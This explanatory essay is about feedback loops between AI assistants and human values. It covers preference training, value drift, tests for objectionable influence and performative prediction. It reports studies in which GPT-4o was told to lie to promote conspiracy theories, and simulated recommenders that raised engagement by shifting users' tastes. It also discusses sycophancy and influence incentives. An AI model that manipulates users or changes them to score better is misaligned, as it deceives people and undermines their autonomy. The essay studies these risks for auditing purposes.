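# Feedback loops between AI systems and human values, culture and choices, and how to audit them

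## How people and AI systems come to shape each other

An AI assistant is a conversational system built on a large language model, a program that learns to produce text by training on very large amounts of writing. People use assistants for advice, drafting and decisions, and developers use what people write, choose and say to train the next version. A feedback loop forms when a system's output changes people and those people then change the system. The idea is older than today's chatbots. *Human-AI Coevolution* (2023) described it for recommender systems, the software that picks the next video or product. Users' choices become training data, the trained recommender influences their later choices, and those choices feed the next round of training. Assistants extend the loop beyond things to click on to explanations and moral advice.

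A great many people are now part of such a loop. *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (OpenAI, August 2026) reported that 1 billion people used ChatGPT each week, for purposes ranging from quick questions to advice and complex decisions. By 2 December, OpenAI was reporting more than 1.2 billion weekly users and over 100 million paying users, according to Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026). Google's Gemini app and Meta AI each have around a billion monthly users, according to *Globalny fenomen. Ponad miliard każdego tygodnia* from the Polish broadcaster TVN24, but monthly counts aren't directly comparable with OpenAI's weekly ones.

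Frequent use of an AI system doesn't prove that it strongly influences people's decisions. In *The social consequences of AI delegation*, Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno (2026) use "delegation" only for cases where someone adopts an AI recommendation in a decision that matters, with little checking or deliberation of their own. They point out that most existing studies measure intentions or self-reported use, and that it is still unknown how common actual delegation is.

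### How developers build an assistant

A developer starts building a language model with books, articles and web pages written by people. The developer trains the model on this text, adjusting it repeatedly until it predicts well how a passage continues. The resulting model can continue a text but doesn't reliably do what a user asks.

The next step is preference training, in which the developer adjusts the model to produce answers that people rate higher or choose more often. Usually, people see two answers to the same request and pick the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict their picks, and the developer then tunes the assistant towards answers that the reward model scores highly.

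Users can also give feedback through ordinary use, without pressing a rating button. In *Learning through Discernment* (2026), a language model scores a user's reaction to an assistant's attempt: 100 for exactly right, 80 for acceptable, 20 for needs adjusting, 0 for wrong, and no score if the reaction is unclear. One version of the model's instructions treats sarcasm, silence and thanks for mere effort as unclear. Someone had to choose that rule, and the choice affects what the assistant learns.

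Shen, Knearem and colleagues (2024) note in *Towards Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* that designers resort to easily specified proxies for what they want, such as the approval of human overseers, and warn that AI systems can find loopholes in these goals. One familiar result is sycophancy, a model's tendency to affirm users' views whether or not they merit it. A training objective may also contain an influence incentive, meaning that a system can score better by changing the people who judge it.

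Developers repeat this process with newer text and feedback, then switch whole groups of users to the new version. OpenAI's August update is a small example. The company changed the model for its Plus and Pro subscribers so that it gave more focused answers and offered a correction when simply agreeing wouldn't help. One company's decision therefore changed how readily an assistant agrees with millions of people. The announcement, headed "tuned for how you use ChatGPT", describes the new behaviour but not the data behind it.

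With memory, the model itself stays the same, but software stores notes about a user, such as their job, tastes or an earlier quarrel with a sister, and adds them to the text the model processes before it answers.

Some assistants also act for their users. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues, 2024) defines advanced assistants as agents that plan and carry out sequences of actions on a user's behalf. OpenAI's "dots" come close to this definition. Mediasat describes them as always on, watching connected email and calendars and browsing websites without waiting for a prompt. An email or booking in such an agent's records is partly the agent's doing, so it is weaker evidence of what the user wants.

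### Values, attitudes, preferences and culture

A man who owns a car but takes the train to work on weekday mornings shows a preference, which is a ranking of the options in front of him. He also supports a new charge on driving into the city centre. This is an attitude, a view for or against one particular thing. Both reflect the importance he gives to protecting the environment, which also affects what he eats and how he votes. This is a value, a general goal or standard that a person uses across many situations. In his town, doctors and shop assistants share the same carriage and nobody thinks less of a person for not driving. These shared habits and expectations, which people pick up from one another and pass on, are part of a culture.

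A person's preferences, attitudes and values can change separately. An assistant that points out a faster bus changes the man's preference but not his values. One that persuades him to stop supporting the driving charge changes his attitude, though he may care about the environment as much as before. His values would shift only if environmental protection came to matter less to him across many decisions. A value shift is any measured change in the importance a person gives to their values, however brief. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026) reports a temporary shift towards more personal priorities after conversations with language models. Value drift is a lasting shift, in a person or a population, caused by AI use. The term does not imply that the change is good or bad.

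Preference training works at the lowest of these levels, recording which answer someone picked. In a review of the possible goals of alignment (the effort to make AI systems do what people intend), Shen and colleagues note that preferences are a poor guide to what people really want or deserve, partly because people adapt their preferences to their circumstances. They favour aligning AI with values instead, but concede that this leaves open which values to use and who selects them.

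### The loop, arrow by arrow

Suppose a woman asks an AI model whether to take a job abroad or stay near her ageing father. Its answer gives her career more weight than she had. She thinks it over and starts to give her career more weight too. Next time, she rates career-minded answers higher, and she writes a post about her decision that reflects this view. The developer then uses ratings and posts from many people like her to update the model, which now favours careers slightly more. Researchers have studied several of these steps.

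In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026), 2,939 people wrote paragraphs of political opinion with and without AI help, and 11,091 readers judged the writers blind. With AI help, the writers seemed more opinionated, competent, positive and demographically privileged. The writers objected to many of these distortions but still preferred the AI-assisted text, even after learning how it changed readers' impressions of them. A developer who records only which version people keep would therefore miss their objections. The researchers also trained reward models that reduced the unwanted distortions, but users accepted the resulting text less often, so a company that optimizes for acceptance has little reason to use them. A further 8,798 readers were more persuaded by AI writing when it distorted more, so the influence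 can reach people who never used the assistant.

People may behave differently when they know their behavior will be used to train an AI. Researchers at Washington University in St. Louis tested this with the Ultimatum Game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. *Role Reversals*, in Communications of the ACM, reports that participants who thought their choices would help train an AI rejected unfair offers more often, even though they gave up money by doing so, and kept doing so later when no AI was involved. Their choices partly reflected what they wanted to teach the AI, and believing they were training it also changed their own behavior, without any output from a model.

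A feedback loop closes when the change in people alters what the system later produces, which none of the effects described so far establishes. If a developer freezes a model, its answers may still change a million readers, but the influence runs one way. A practical test is whether the model's later answers would have been different if people had not changed. Experiments that measure influence in only one direction can't answer that. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno report that one important closed loop remains unstudied, in which people's output grows more alike under AI influence and then trains the systems that influenced it.

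Alignment research has mostly studied how to fit AI to people. Shen and colleagues reviewed more than 400 papers and found that the field often treats this as a static problem and neglects how people's aims change as they use AI. They propose a second direction, "aligning humans to AI", which includes people learning to understand and criticise these systems, so some of the changes an assistant brings about in people are just learning.

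### Four loops at different speeds

The quickest loop takes minutes and runs within a conversation, where each answer depends on the user's last message and influences the next one. *Characterizing and modeling harms from interactions with design patterns in AI interfaces* (2024) writes this as a formula in which the next output is a function of the previous output and of the user's input multiplied by a coefficient α, so a larger α gives the user's input more weight. Over a long exchange, the model's guess about what the user wants can harden, because the model answers in line with the guess, the user replies within the frame of that answer, and the reply looks like confirmation. *Alignment Drift in Long-Term Human-LLM Interaction* (2026) proposes that this kind of accumulating inference causes drift between one user and one system. Starting a new chat clears the accumulated inferences unless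 something carries over from the old one.

Stored memory carries over for days or months. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) presents a mathematical model in which an assistant keeps a running average of a user's values and pulls the user towards that average. Because the average lags behind the user's current values, the assistant pulls a user whose values are changing back towards their earlier ones, which slows the change. The simulation assumes this pull, so its results aren't evidence that real assistants exert it.

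Retraining a model on data from all users takes weeks or months, and it spreads the reactions of those who rate answers to everyone, including people who have never rated one. *Alignment Drift in Long-Term Human-LLM Interaction* calls it an open question whether individual drifts amplify or cancel one another in a group. If they amplify one another, the worst outcome is lock-in, where one set of beliefs or values dominates and contrary evidence no longer dislodges it.

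Published text is usually the slowest route. People post writing online that an assistant has influenced, and developers gather it to train a later model, often a year or more afterwards. Even descriptions of AI use can affect later models this way. *Social Priors* (2026) trained models on four matched sets of documents that portrayed AI users differently, and found that the portrayals affected how much the models trusted and cooperated with others, including kinds of counterpart the documents never mentioned.

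This last loop is easy to confuse with model collapse, in which models trained on other models' text lose information about the original human writing. Developers can reduce model collapse by filtering out synthetic text or keeping archives of text from before AI. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno argue that these measures don't affect the loop through people, because a person may type every word herself and still be repeating views she learned from an assistant.

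### Loop gain, with a worked illustration

Engineers call feedback negative if it shrinks a deviation and positive if it enlarges it. Loop gain measures how much of a deviation returns after one trip around the loop. The deviation settles if the gain is below 1 and grows if it is above 1.

The following numbers are made up for illustration. Let a user's lean on some question be 10, where 0 is neutral. After each exchange the user's new lean is part their original lean and part the model's:

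u(next) = 0.7 × original lean + 0.3 × model's lean

Suppose also that the model exaggerates, returning 1.5 times the user's current lean. On the first pass the model's lean is 15, and the user moves to 7 + 4.5 = 11.5. The second pass gives about 12.2 and the third about 12.5. Each step is 0.45 times the one before, because the loop gain is 0.3 × 1.5 = 0.45. The user's lean settles where another pass changes nothing, at 7/0.55, or about 12.7, which is 1.27 times the original.

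An experimenter who measured people after one conversation would find a shift of 1.5 points, just over half of the eventual 2.7. The gap widens quickly with stronger exaggeration. If the model returned 3 times the user's lean, the gain would be 0.9, and a first shift of 6 points would lead to a final one of 60. If the model returned more than about 3.3 times the lean, the gain (0.3 times the exaggeration) would exceed 1, and the shift would keep growing instead of settling. On a real questionnaire, the answers would reach the end of the scale.

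The loop settles because the 0.7 in the formula ties the user to their original lean. If the 0.7 applied to the user's current lean instead, the same exaggeration of 1.5 would increase the lean by 15 per cent on every pass, without limit. The first measurement would be 11.5 in both cases, so a study with a single exposure can't show whether a loop will settle or keep growing.

It can also mislead in the other direction, because a shift that fades before the next conversation isn't carried forward, and a model that reflected a weaker version of the user's own lean would pull people towards neutral. The number of passes through the loop matters too. TechSpot cites a claim by OpenAI that people send around 50 per cent more messages a day six months after signing up, which is some evidence of repetition. If that figure covers only those who stayed, part of the rise comes from casual users leaving.

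### What an auditor needs to see

An audit is a structured examination of a system against stated questions, by someone able to report what they find. A single examination is not enough for a slow feedback loop, which calls for longitudinal monitoring, or repeating the same measurements on a system or a group of people over a long period. *Long-term Measurements* (2026) lists "value & goal drift" among the chatbot effects that grow with extended use or appear only with extended use. Oversight is the power to inspect a system and require changes to it. An auditor without that power behind them can publish findings but can't require changes.

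Anyone auditing a feedback loop needs to see the system's answers, the changes in its users, and the material that goes back into training. Most testing covers only the answers. Gabriel and colleagues call this an evaluation gap, because tests of the model alone are less sensitive to what happens once people use it. Following users over time would show whether they change, but not whether those changes feed back into the model. To find that out, an auditor would need to know which ratings, conversations and documents the developer used in training, and how much weight each had.

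Outsiders can ask a public assistant questions, and they can recruit volunteers and follow them for a year. But the developer holds the training records. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno observe that most of the conversations are also private.

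## When a change in someone's values is a problem

If a questionnaire shows that someone's values have shifted after six months with an AI assistant, that alone doesn't show harm. A woman who has a child at thirty often cares more about security than she did at twenty-five. A man who moves to a new city and makes friends at a food bank may find a year later that helping strangers matters more to him. Nobody thinks the child or the friends did anything wrong. *Rethinking How AI Embeds and Adapts to Human Values* (Tzeng and Dignum, 2025) points out that values aren't innate, and that culture, major life events and a person's own behaviour shape them.

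A change in someone's behavior may not reflect a lasting change in their values. Tzeng and Dignum describe an employee who values honesty and whose manager tells her to withhold information from a client during negotiations. Anyone who read only her emails from that period might conclude that she had stopped caring about honesty. People often make such short-term compromises and tend to return to their values later.

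### Four tests for an objectionable change

Most objections to an AI system changing someone's values come down to one of four complaints, and each complaint gives a test.

A change in someone's values fails the endorsement test if the person would reject the change after learning how it came about and taking time to think it over.

The process test concerns how the influence worked. A change in someone's values fails the test if the influence bypassed their reasoning, so that bad reasons would have moved them as far as good ones. Repeating a slogan to someone until it feels true works this way. A change also fails if the person didn't know something about the influence that would have led them to discount it, such as that a seemingly neutral recommendation was paid for.

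The baseline test compares a person's values with a counterfactual baseline, an estimate of how those values would have developed without the AI system. A change fails the test if the two differ. Suppose a nurse who uses an AI assistant rates the importance of achievement at 3.0 out of 6 in January and 3.6 in December, while similar nurses who didn't use it went from 3.0 to 3.4. Her rating rose by 0.6, but it is only 0.2 above the baseline. If her rating had stayed at 3.0 while theirs rose, a before-and-after survey would show no change, even though the assistant might have kept her rating from rising.

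The interest test concerns who gains. A change fails it if it benefits whoever runs the system and costs the person something.

Anthropic's definition of disempowerment covers distorted beliefs, inauthentic value judgements and actions at odds with a person's own values. It overlaps with the endorsement and process tests.

### Talking someone out of a conspiracy theory

In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) asked American adults to describe a conspiracy theory they found convincing and the evidence that had persuaded them. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo summarized each account in one sentence, and participants rated how confident they were that it was true, from 0 to 100. The researchers then randomly assigned the believers to one of two conversations with the model. In the treatment group, they gave the model the person's reasons and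 instructed it to "very effectively persuade" them out of the belief. In the control group, the model chatted with participants about firefighters, the American medical system, or whether dogs are better than cats. The conversations had three rounds and took about eight minutes.

In the first experiment, belief fell by 16.8 points more in the treatment group than in the control group. Of the treated participants, 27.4 per cent ended up below the midpoint of the scale, against 2.4 per cent of the controls. In a second experiment, the difference was 12.3 points. The researchers followed up with the first group after ten days and after two months, and found no significant rebound.

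Those figures predate a correction. In 2026 the journal *Science*, which had published the study, issued an *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*. In it, Phelan explains that the paper and its analysis code applied the screening criteria inconsistently, and that a code-merging error had added extraneous rows to the public dataset. That September the researchers posted corrected data as *Data from: Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, with 2,044 people in the main analyses instead of 2,190. They still report a reduction of about 20 per cent that lasted two months. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan told Retraction Watch (*Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*) that he and his students had reproduced the results in two independent experiments. The effect sizes may change slightly, but the finding looks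 sound.

This is the easiest of the hard cases because a conspiracy theory is a belief about what happened rather than a value, and evidence can count for or against it. The dialogue clearly fails the baseline test, since the control group's beliefs barely changed, yet few people would call the result a harm. A departure from the baseline is therefore not enough to make a change objectionable. The test is more useful for ruling cases out, because without a departure there is no effect to object to.

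The evidence on endorsement is indirect but favourable. Participants had two months to return to old videos and like-minded friends, and on average their belief didn't strengthen again. In Science News' *Talking to a chatbot may weaken someone’s belief in conspiracy theories*, the psychologist Robbie Sutton doubts that the change goes very deep, because the longings that drew people to these theories remain. Most participants still believed their theory afterwards, according to the article.

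The process looks good at first. A professional fact-checker judged 127 of 128 sampled claims by the model to be true. *Just the facts* varied features of the dialogue across eight versions with 1,297 participants, and the effect survived most of the changes. Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) found in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* that the dialogues also work when people think the AI is a human. If the dialogue works either way, knowing the truth would probably not have led those participants to discount it, so hiding that they were talking to an AI passes the process test, even if people object to the lie on other grounds.

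AI models can also change people's beliefs by lying. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, recruited people who were unsure about a conspiracy theory and told a model to argue either for it or against it, with permission to lie. A version of GPT-4o without most of its safeguards lowered belief by 12.1 points when it argued against the theory and raised belief by 13.6 when it argued for it. Ordinary GPT-4o produced similar shifts. Participants found the model more informative and more collaborative when it argued for the theory than when it argued against it, and rated it about equally unbiased in both cases.

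On a strict reading, this result counts against the honest dialogue too. If bad evidence moves people as far as good evidence, both conversations fail the process test, even though participants in both were weighing reasons, because they couldn't easily check the material they were reasoning from. The test therefore also needs to require that what the system tells the person is true. This requirement makes a practical difference. When the researchers told GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments, its ability to raise belief fell by about two-thirds, to 4.6 points, while its ability to lower belief stayed about the same.

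One participant's ratings show why a person's endorsement of a change must be informed. The participant was initially 49 per cent sure that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control behaviour. This rose to 99 per cent after GPT-4o argued for the theory with invented evidence, then fell to 10 per cent after a second conversation corrected the false claims. If asked between the two conversations, the participant would probably have endorsed the change enthusiastically.

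The result of the interest test depends on who runs the dialogue. The researchers gained a publication without obvious harm to participants, but a government could use the same method against correct suspicions. About 1 per cent of participants in the 2024 study named a real conspiracy, such as the CIA's MK Ultra programme. The dialogue didn't significantly lower their belief, but the method may still weaken correct suspicions, because with so few people the estimate ranges from a fall of 39 points to a rise of 52.

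Facts aren't always available to check. Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, had people discuss conspiracy theories with a language model within days of the 2024 attempt to assassinate Donald Trump and the 2025 killing of Charlie Kirk, an American political activist. Belief fell by about 7 points in both experiments. The public knew almost nothing about the man who shot at Trump, and in that experiment the model's arguments relied less on facts than they do for older theories, and more on open questions and waiting for evidence.

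About a month after the Kirk experiment, people who had gone through the dialogue scored 3.3 points lower on general conspiracy beliefs, such as the belief that hidden groups control world events, but not on theories about a more recent shooting. The evidence is only suggestive, but it raises a question of consent, because these people had discussed one event and their general readiness to suspect a plot may have changed. That readiness affects how someone sees many situations, as a value would.

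### A user who grows more ambitious

Suppose the nurse from the earlier example asked an assistant in January whether to apply for a job as ward manager. Over the year it helped her with applications, salary figures and a five-year plan, and by December achievement mattered more to her. Gabriel and colleagues expect people to use assistants to make long-term plans and even to choose life goals, so cases like hers may become common.

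Her verdict on the change may depend on when she is asked. By December she is pleased with it. In January she might have been pleased to hear it was coming, or dismayed at how rarely she would eat with her children.

The assistant may have had a hidden influence on her even though the salary figures were right, she knew she was talking to an AI, and she could have stopped at any time. Suppose it compared her options by pay and promotion nine times out of ten and by time at home only once. None of those answers is false, and she may think the emphasis reflects her own questions. To find out whether the assistant leans this way with everyone, somebody would have to compare thousands of users' conversations, which she can't do. The influence was hidden if the assistant does lean this way and she would have allowed for that had she known.

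Her baseline is hard to estimate. People who ask for career advice are already thinking about their careers, so if we compared her with nurses who never asked, we would attribute to the assistant a change that had already begun. It would be fairer to compare her with nurses who asked a mentor the same question, but mentors have their own leanings, and some now use assistants too. Röttger and colleagues found that AI-assisted writing can persuade readers who haven't used an assistant, so a group free of AI influence may be hard to find.

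If ambitious users keep their subscriptions longer, the company gains from her change, but whether she has lost anything depends on which values she judges by. The missed dinners are a loss by her January values but an investment by her December ones. The interest test is clear only for losses she would recognise at both times, such as money spent on a useless course or an application that failed because the assistant had exaggerated her chances.

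On balance, her new ambition isn't a problem in itself. She would have a fair complaint if the assistant pushed career-minded answers on everyone and nobody told her it was doing so.

### When the change rewrites the standard

Someone's endorsement of a change in their values is hard to rely on, because the standard they judge it by may also have changed. Suppose a man talks to an assistant most evenings. It praises self-reliance a little more each month, and he gradually sees less of his friends. After a year he says that he doesn't miss them and that needing people was a weakness. He endorses the change, but he judges it by the value he now places on self-reliance, which is part of what changed.

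Some made-up numbers illustrate the circle. Suppose his old life scores 8 for friendship and 3 for independence, and his new life scores 2 for friendship and 9 for independence. He originally gave friendship a weight of 0.7 and independence 0.3, so the old life totaled 5.6 + 0.9 = 6.5 and the new one 1.4 + 2.7 = 4.1. His year with the assistant has swapped those weights, so the old life now totals 4.5 and the new one 6.9. Each life comes out 2.4 points ahead when judged by the values that go with it.

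Judging the change by his new values is circular, because the change produced them. But many deep changes, including the ones people are later grateful for, look like losses when judged by the person's old values. Asking what he would want after ideal reflection doesn't solve the problem, because someone has to say what ideal reflection includes, and a man who now prizes self-reliance may start reflecting from that value.

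In *Sour Grapes* (1983), Jon Elster discusses the fable of the fox who can't reach the grapes and decides they are sour. He calls this an adaptive preference, a want that adjusts to what is available without the person noticing. Deliberately training oneself to want less, as the Stoics advised, is different because the person chooses it. Elster also distinguishes adaptive preferences from learning by asking whether the preference would reverse if the missing option came back.

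Suppose the man's friends, tired of his excuses, stopped calling. If they called again and he went gladly, his talk of self-reliance was sour grapes. But after long enough alone, he might stay home anyway, and then his preference would look like something he had learned. Elster's check therefore works poorly on lasting influences, which matter most for value drift.

Asking people in advance doesn't settle the matter either, for a reason L. A. Paul gives in *Transformative Experience* (2014). Someone deciding whether to have a child can't know what it will be like for her, and the experience may change what she cares about, so she can't simply judge the outcome by her present values. Paul suggests treating the decision as a choice about whether to discover who she will become. A prospective parent at least knows that she faces such a choice. The man didn't know this when he asked about recipes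 and emails, and eventually about whether he owed a friend an apology.

Nora Ammann's essay series *The Value Change Problem* (2023) applies these worries to AI. She argues that values are malleable, that only some changes in them are legitimate, and that AI systems can influence which changes occur. Developers therefore can't make a system safe just by fitting it to the values people hold today. She warns against both causing illegitimate change and preventing legitimate change. A developer who penalised every shift away from a baseline might save this man's friendships but also keep someone else from outgrowing a prejudice.

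### What process tests catch and what they miss

Ammann judges whether a change is legitimate by how it comes about, especially by how far the person could direct or resist it. This is the most promising way out of the circle. Without deciding how much friendship is worth, an auditor can find out whether the assistant told the man anything false or ever made the case for his friends, and whether the company had instructed it to keep him talking.

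But the nurse's case showed one gap in the process test, which is that a system can mislead by emphasis without making a false statement. The idea of bypassing someone's reasoning creates another. Music, a parent's death and a year spent working with the dying all change people without giving them an argument. If every such influence failed the test, most of growing up would fail it. Exempting some of them requires a moral judgement about which ways of being moved are acceptable.

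The process can also change how a person reasons. In the experiment by Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, trust in AI rose by 0.52 on a seven-point scale after conversations that promoted a conspiracy theory and by 0.37 after conversations that argued against one. A user who has come to trust an assistant more than his friends will give its next argument more weight and believe he is judging it fairly. But his judgment will then depend on trust that came from earlier conversations with the assistant.

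Process tests are therefore good at catching lies and concealed purposes, but much worse at catching an assistant that tells the truth and, over time, always emphasizes the facts that favor the same side.

### Populations

All four tests apply to one person at a time, so every member of a group can pass them while the group as a whole loses variety. Five friends might, for example, differ on how far to put tradition before change, at 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 on a scale of 100. They all consult the same assistant, which gives each of them sound reasons to see the other side, and each moves halfway towards 50. They now stand at 30, 40, 50, 60 and 70, and everyone is happy to have become more balanced. The average is still 50, but the distance between the two furthest friends has halved. This is homogenisation, a fall in the variety of expression, ideas or values across a group.

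Small languages sometimes disappear in a similar way. Parents have good reasons to raise a child in the language that offers more jobs, and no single family's decision ends the old one. The old language was a shared good that no individual could protect. With values, the shared good is partly having people who disagree and can therefore notice a mistake, and it matters even to people who never used the assistant. Gabriel and colleagues hold that assistants should respond to the competing claims of users, developers and society, but the interest test covers only the claims of users and developers.

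Less variety isn't always bad, however. In societies where nearly everyone rejects slavery, views on it vary less than they once did, and few people regret the change. Whether a loss of variety is bad depends on which views are disappearing and whether anyone could revive them if the majority turned out to be wrong.

### What an auditor can report

An auditor can do useful work without settling any of this. Much of what the four tests require is a matter of fact, and an auditor can report only that part and leave the verdict to users, courts or legislators. This partly answers the worry that auditors would police people's values.

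| | What an auditor can report | What needs a moral judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Size | How far people's values moved from the estimated baseline, and how long the difference lasted | How large a change should require someone's consent |
| Direction | Which values gained importance, which lost it, and whether the group became more alike | Whether the new priorities are better or worse |
| Cause | How much of the change the assistant produced, and which of its answers produced it | Whether that kind of influence is acceptable |
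| Awareness | Whether people noticed the change, and what they knew about the system and its owner | Whether approval after the event makes up for not knowing |

Claims about what caused a change are far more reliable for groups than for individuals. In the first experiment by Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2.4 per cent of the control group dropped below the midpoint of the belief scale after chatting about an unrelated topic. If the same share of the treated group would have done so anyway, the debunking made no difference to about one in eleven of the treated people who became doubters, and nobody can tell which ones. Similarly, an auditor could show that an assistant makes nurses more ambitious without being able to tell a particular nurse that it changed her.

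Asking people whether the assistant seemed fair isn't enough to establish whether they are aware of a change in their priorities. Participants in the 2026 experiments rated the misleading and honest versions as equally unbiased. An auditor would do better to ask people how they think their priorities have changed and compare their answers with the measured changes.

Direction is the least neutral of the four, because it depends on the questionnaire. Many researchers use the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's system of values, which treats achievement and power as opposed to concern for other people. On this measure, the nurse's ambition can look like less concern for others, even if she wants the manager's job so that she can hire more staff for her patients. Tzeng and Dignum recommend the system as a starting point but acknowledge that it may oversimplify people's values and overstate how universal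 they are. They also point out that the same value can support opposite actions. Concern for the community, for example, can lead one person to defend a polluting factory for its jobs and another to oppose it for its smoke. An auditor should therefore publish the questions along with the scores, and ask at least some people what they meant by their answers.

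## Training a model on reactions it has itself influenced

An assistant can change its users without anyone at the company wanting it to. Repeatedly retraining it on their reactions is enough, because those reactions already reflect what earlier versions told them. The mathematics is easiest to follow in a much simpler system that predicts a single outcome.

### Predictions that change what they predict

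A bank's model rates a loan applicant as risky, so the bank charges her a high interest rate, and the larger payments make her more likely to default. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) uses this example to introduce "performative" predictions, which influence their own targets. Developers normally look for the model with the lowest average error on a fixed dataset, but here the data depend on which model the bank is using. Perdomo and colleagues write D(θ) for the data that result from deploying a model with settings θ, and they judge each model by its average error on its own D(θ).

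A model is stable if retraining it on the data it produced gives back the same model:

θ(stable) = the θ with the lowest average error on D(θ(stable))

A model is optimal if no other model would do better on the data that the other model produced:

θ(optimal) = the θ with the lowest average error on D(θ)

Perdomo and colleagues show the difference with a coin whose bias depends partly on the forecast. The same arithmetic works for an imaginary news app. Suppose keen readers would open 70 per cent of political stories if the app gave them no extra prominence. The app makes these stories more prominent when it expects a reader to open them, so each point of its forecast above 50 raises the true rate by 0.2 points. A forecast of 70 per cent raises the true rate to 74. After retraining, the app forecasts 74 and the true rate becomes 74.8. With further retraining, both numbers settle at 75, where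 the forecast is exactly right and retraining changes nothing.

The app's error would be lowest if it forecast 83.3 per cent instead of 75. Readers would then open 76.7 per cent of the stories, so the forecast would be too high, but its average squared error would fall from 0.1875 to 0.1833 because readers with stronger habits are easier to predict. This forecast is best only for the app's accuracy, since the calculation leaves out whether anyone wanted to read more politics.

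Ordinary retraining stops at 75 because the developer takes the latest data as given in each round. Even so, it moves readers by five points without anyone aiming to. To reach 83.3, the developer needs a method that accounts for the app's effect on readers and exploits it.

Retraining doesn't always settle. Perdomo and colleagues prove that it converges on a single stable point if

ε < γ/β

The sensitivity ε is the most the data can shift when the model's settings move by one unit. The curvature γ measures how sharply the error rises as the settings move away from the best ones, and β limits how fast the slope of the error can change when the settings or the data change. Each round multiplies the distance to the stable point by at most εβ/γ, so the loop gain can't exceed this number. In the news app, the distance shrinks to a fifth each round, from 5 points to 1 to 0.2.

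If the conditions fail, retraining may never settle. In one of the researchers' examples, the outcome is always the opposite of the forecast, so retraining switches the model's forecast between 0 and 1 forever.

Perdomo and colleagues also show that stable and optimal models lie close together when the data aren't very sensitive to the model and the error function curves steeply enough. But *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) describes a case where ε is below the limit but more than half of it, and retraining settles on the model with the highest error of all. Later work has mostly improved convergence, though a model that has stopped changing may still have moved people a long way from where they started. Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami (2024), in *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction*, got retraining to converge faster and for a broader class of problems by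 using data from earlier rounds as well as the latest one. A review, *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), describes a variant that also protects underrepresented groups.

The convergence proof doesn't apply to an assistant, because a language model's error doesn't have the bowl shape that the proof needs. The framework also assumes that the same model produces the same data whenever the developer deploys it, which leaves out value drift, the effect that matters most here. People who have talked to an assistant for a year may react differently from people who have just started using it.

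### When changing people pays

The step from 75 to 83.3 in the news app is a small influence incentive. The incentive can be much larger in reinforcement learning, where a system tries out actions and training strengthens the ones that led to more reward. If the reward is a user's total engagement over a long period, an action can increase it by making the user easier to please later.

In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) simulated a recommender that influences its users' tastes. They represented each user's tastes as a direction on a circle. Users in some parts of the circle chose more predictably, so the recommender could get more engagement from them. Users' tastes also drifted towards ones they expected the recommender to satisfy.

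The researchers trained one recommender to maximise engagement over the long term and a "myopic" one to consider only the next choice. They scored the recommendations by the user's tastes at the time, by the tastes the user began with, and, as a baseline, by the tastes the user would have developed if a recommender had picked items at random.

| Recommender | Score by tastes at the time (engagement) | Score by initial tastes | Score by tastes under random picks |
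|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-term, with a penalty for shifting tastes | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-term recommender earned the most engagement by pushing users away from their initial tastes and into one region of the circle. Its recommendations had close to zero value when judged by those initial tastes. The myopic recommender pushed users the same way, but less far. The third recommender, which the researchers trained on all three scores with equal weight, kept users much closer to both reference points but earned about 30 per cent less engagement than the long-term recommender. Carroll and colleagues call this a slight loss, but a company that depends on engagement might disagree.

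A real company can't observe its users' tastes directly, so the researchers trained a second model to infer tastes from past choices and repeated the exercise using its estimates. The estimates ranked the penalised recommender above the unpenalised one, as the true scores did. But they gave the unpenalised recommender a total of 7.17 across the three scores, when its true total was 3.36. An auditor using this method would have identified the worse recommender but underestimated how bad it was.

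Carroll and colleagues deliberately chose a setting in which a recommender is rewarded for shifting users' tastes. They noted that nobody had yet measured how much harmful influence of this kind real recommenders have.

### Which version of a person to please

The penalty works only if the developer has decided which tastes to protect. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, study that choice in general terms. The usual mathematical model of a decision problem scores what happens with one fixed reward function. Carroll and colleagues let the reward function change, including through the system's own actions. They say an objective creates an incentive for influence if every best strategy makes a person's preferences develop differently than they would if the system did nothing.

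Their main example is Bob, who doesn't believe in conspiracy theories. Each day an AI system can show him conspiracy content or leave him alone. One day of content makes him a believer, and one day without it turns him back into a sceptic. As a sceptic, Bob gives 10 points to being left alone and −100 to seeing the content. As a believer, he gives −100 to being left alone and 100 to seeing it. Over three days, the totals are:

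| Plan | Judged by his initial preferences | Judged by his preferences at each moment | Judged by his final preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave him alone | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Show him the content every day | −300 | 100 | 300 |

Bob hates the first day and enjoys the other two, so showing him the content scores −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 by the moment-to-moment standard. If the system ran for only two days, showing him the content would total 0 and leaving him alone would total 20, so that standard would favour leaving him alone instead. The final standard would still favour showing him the content, by 200 to 20.

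In another case, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, the three standards lead to three different plans. A man named Derek wants above all to be a poet, but he would dislike the life if he became one. An assistant that served his initial preferences would push him into poetry and keep him there. One that served his preferences at each moment would leave him alone. One that served his final preferences would make him write poetry until just before the end and then let him stop, so that he could look back fondly on a life he had disliked at the time.

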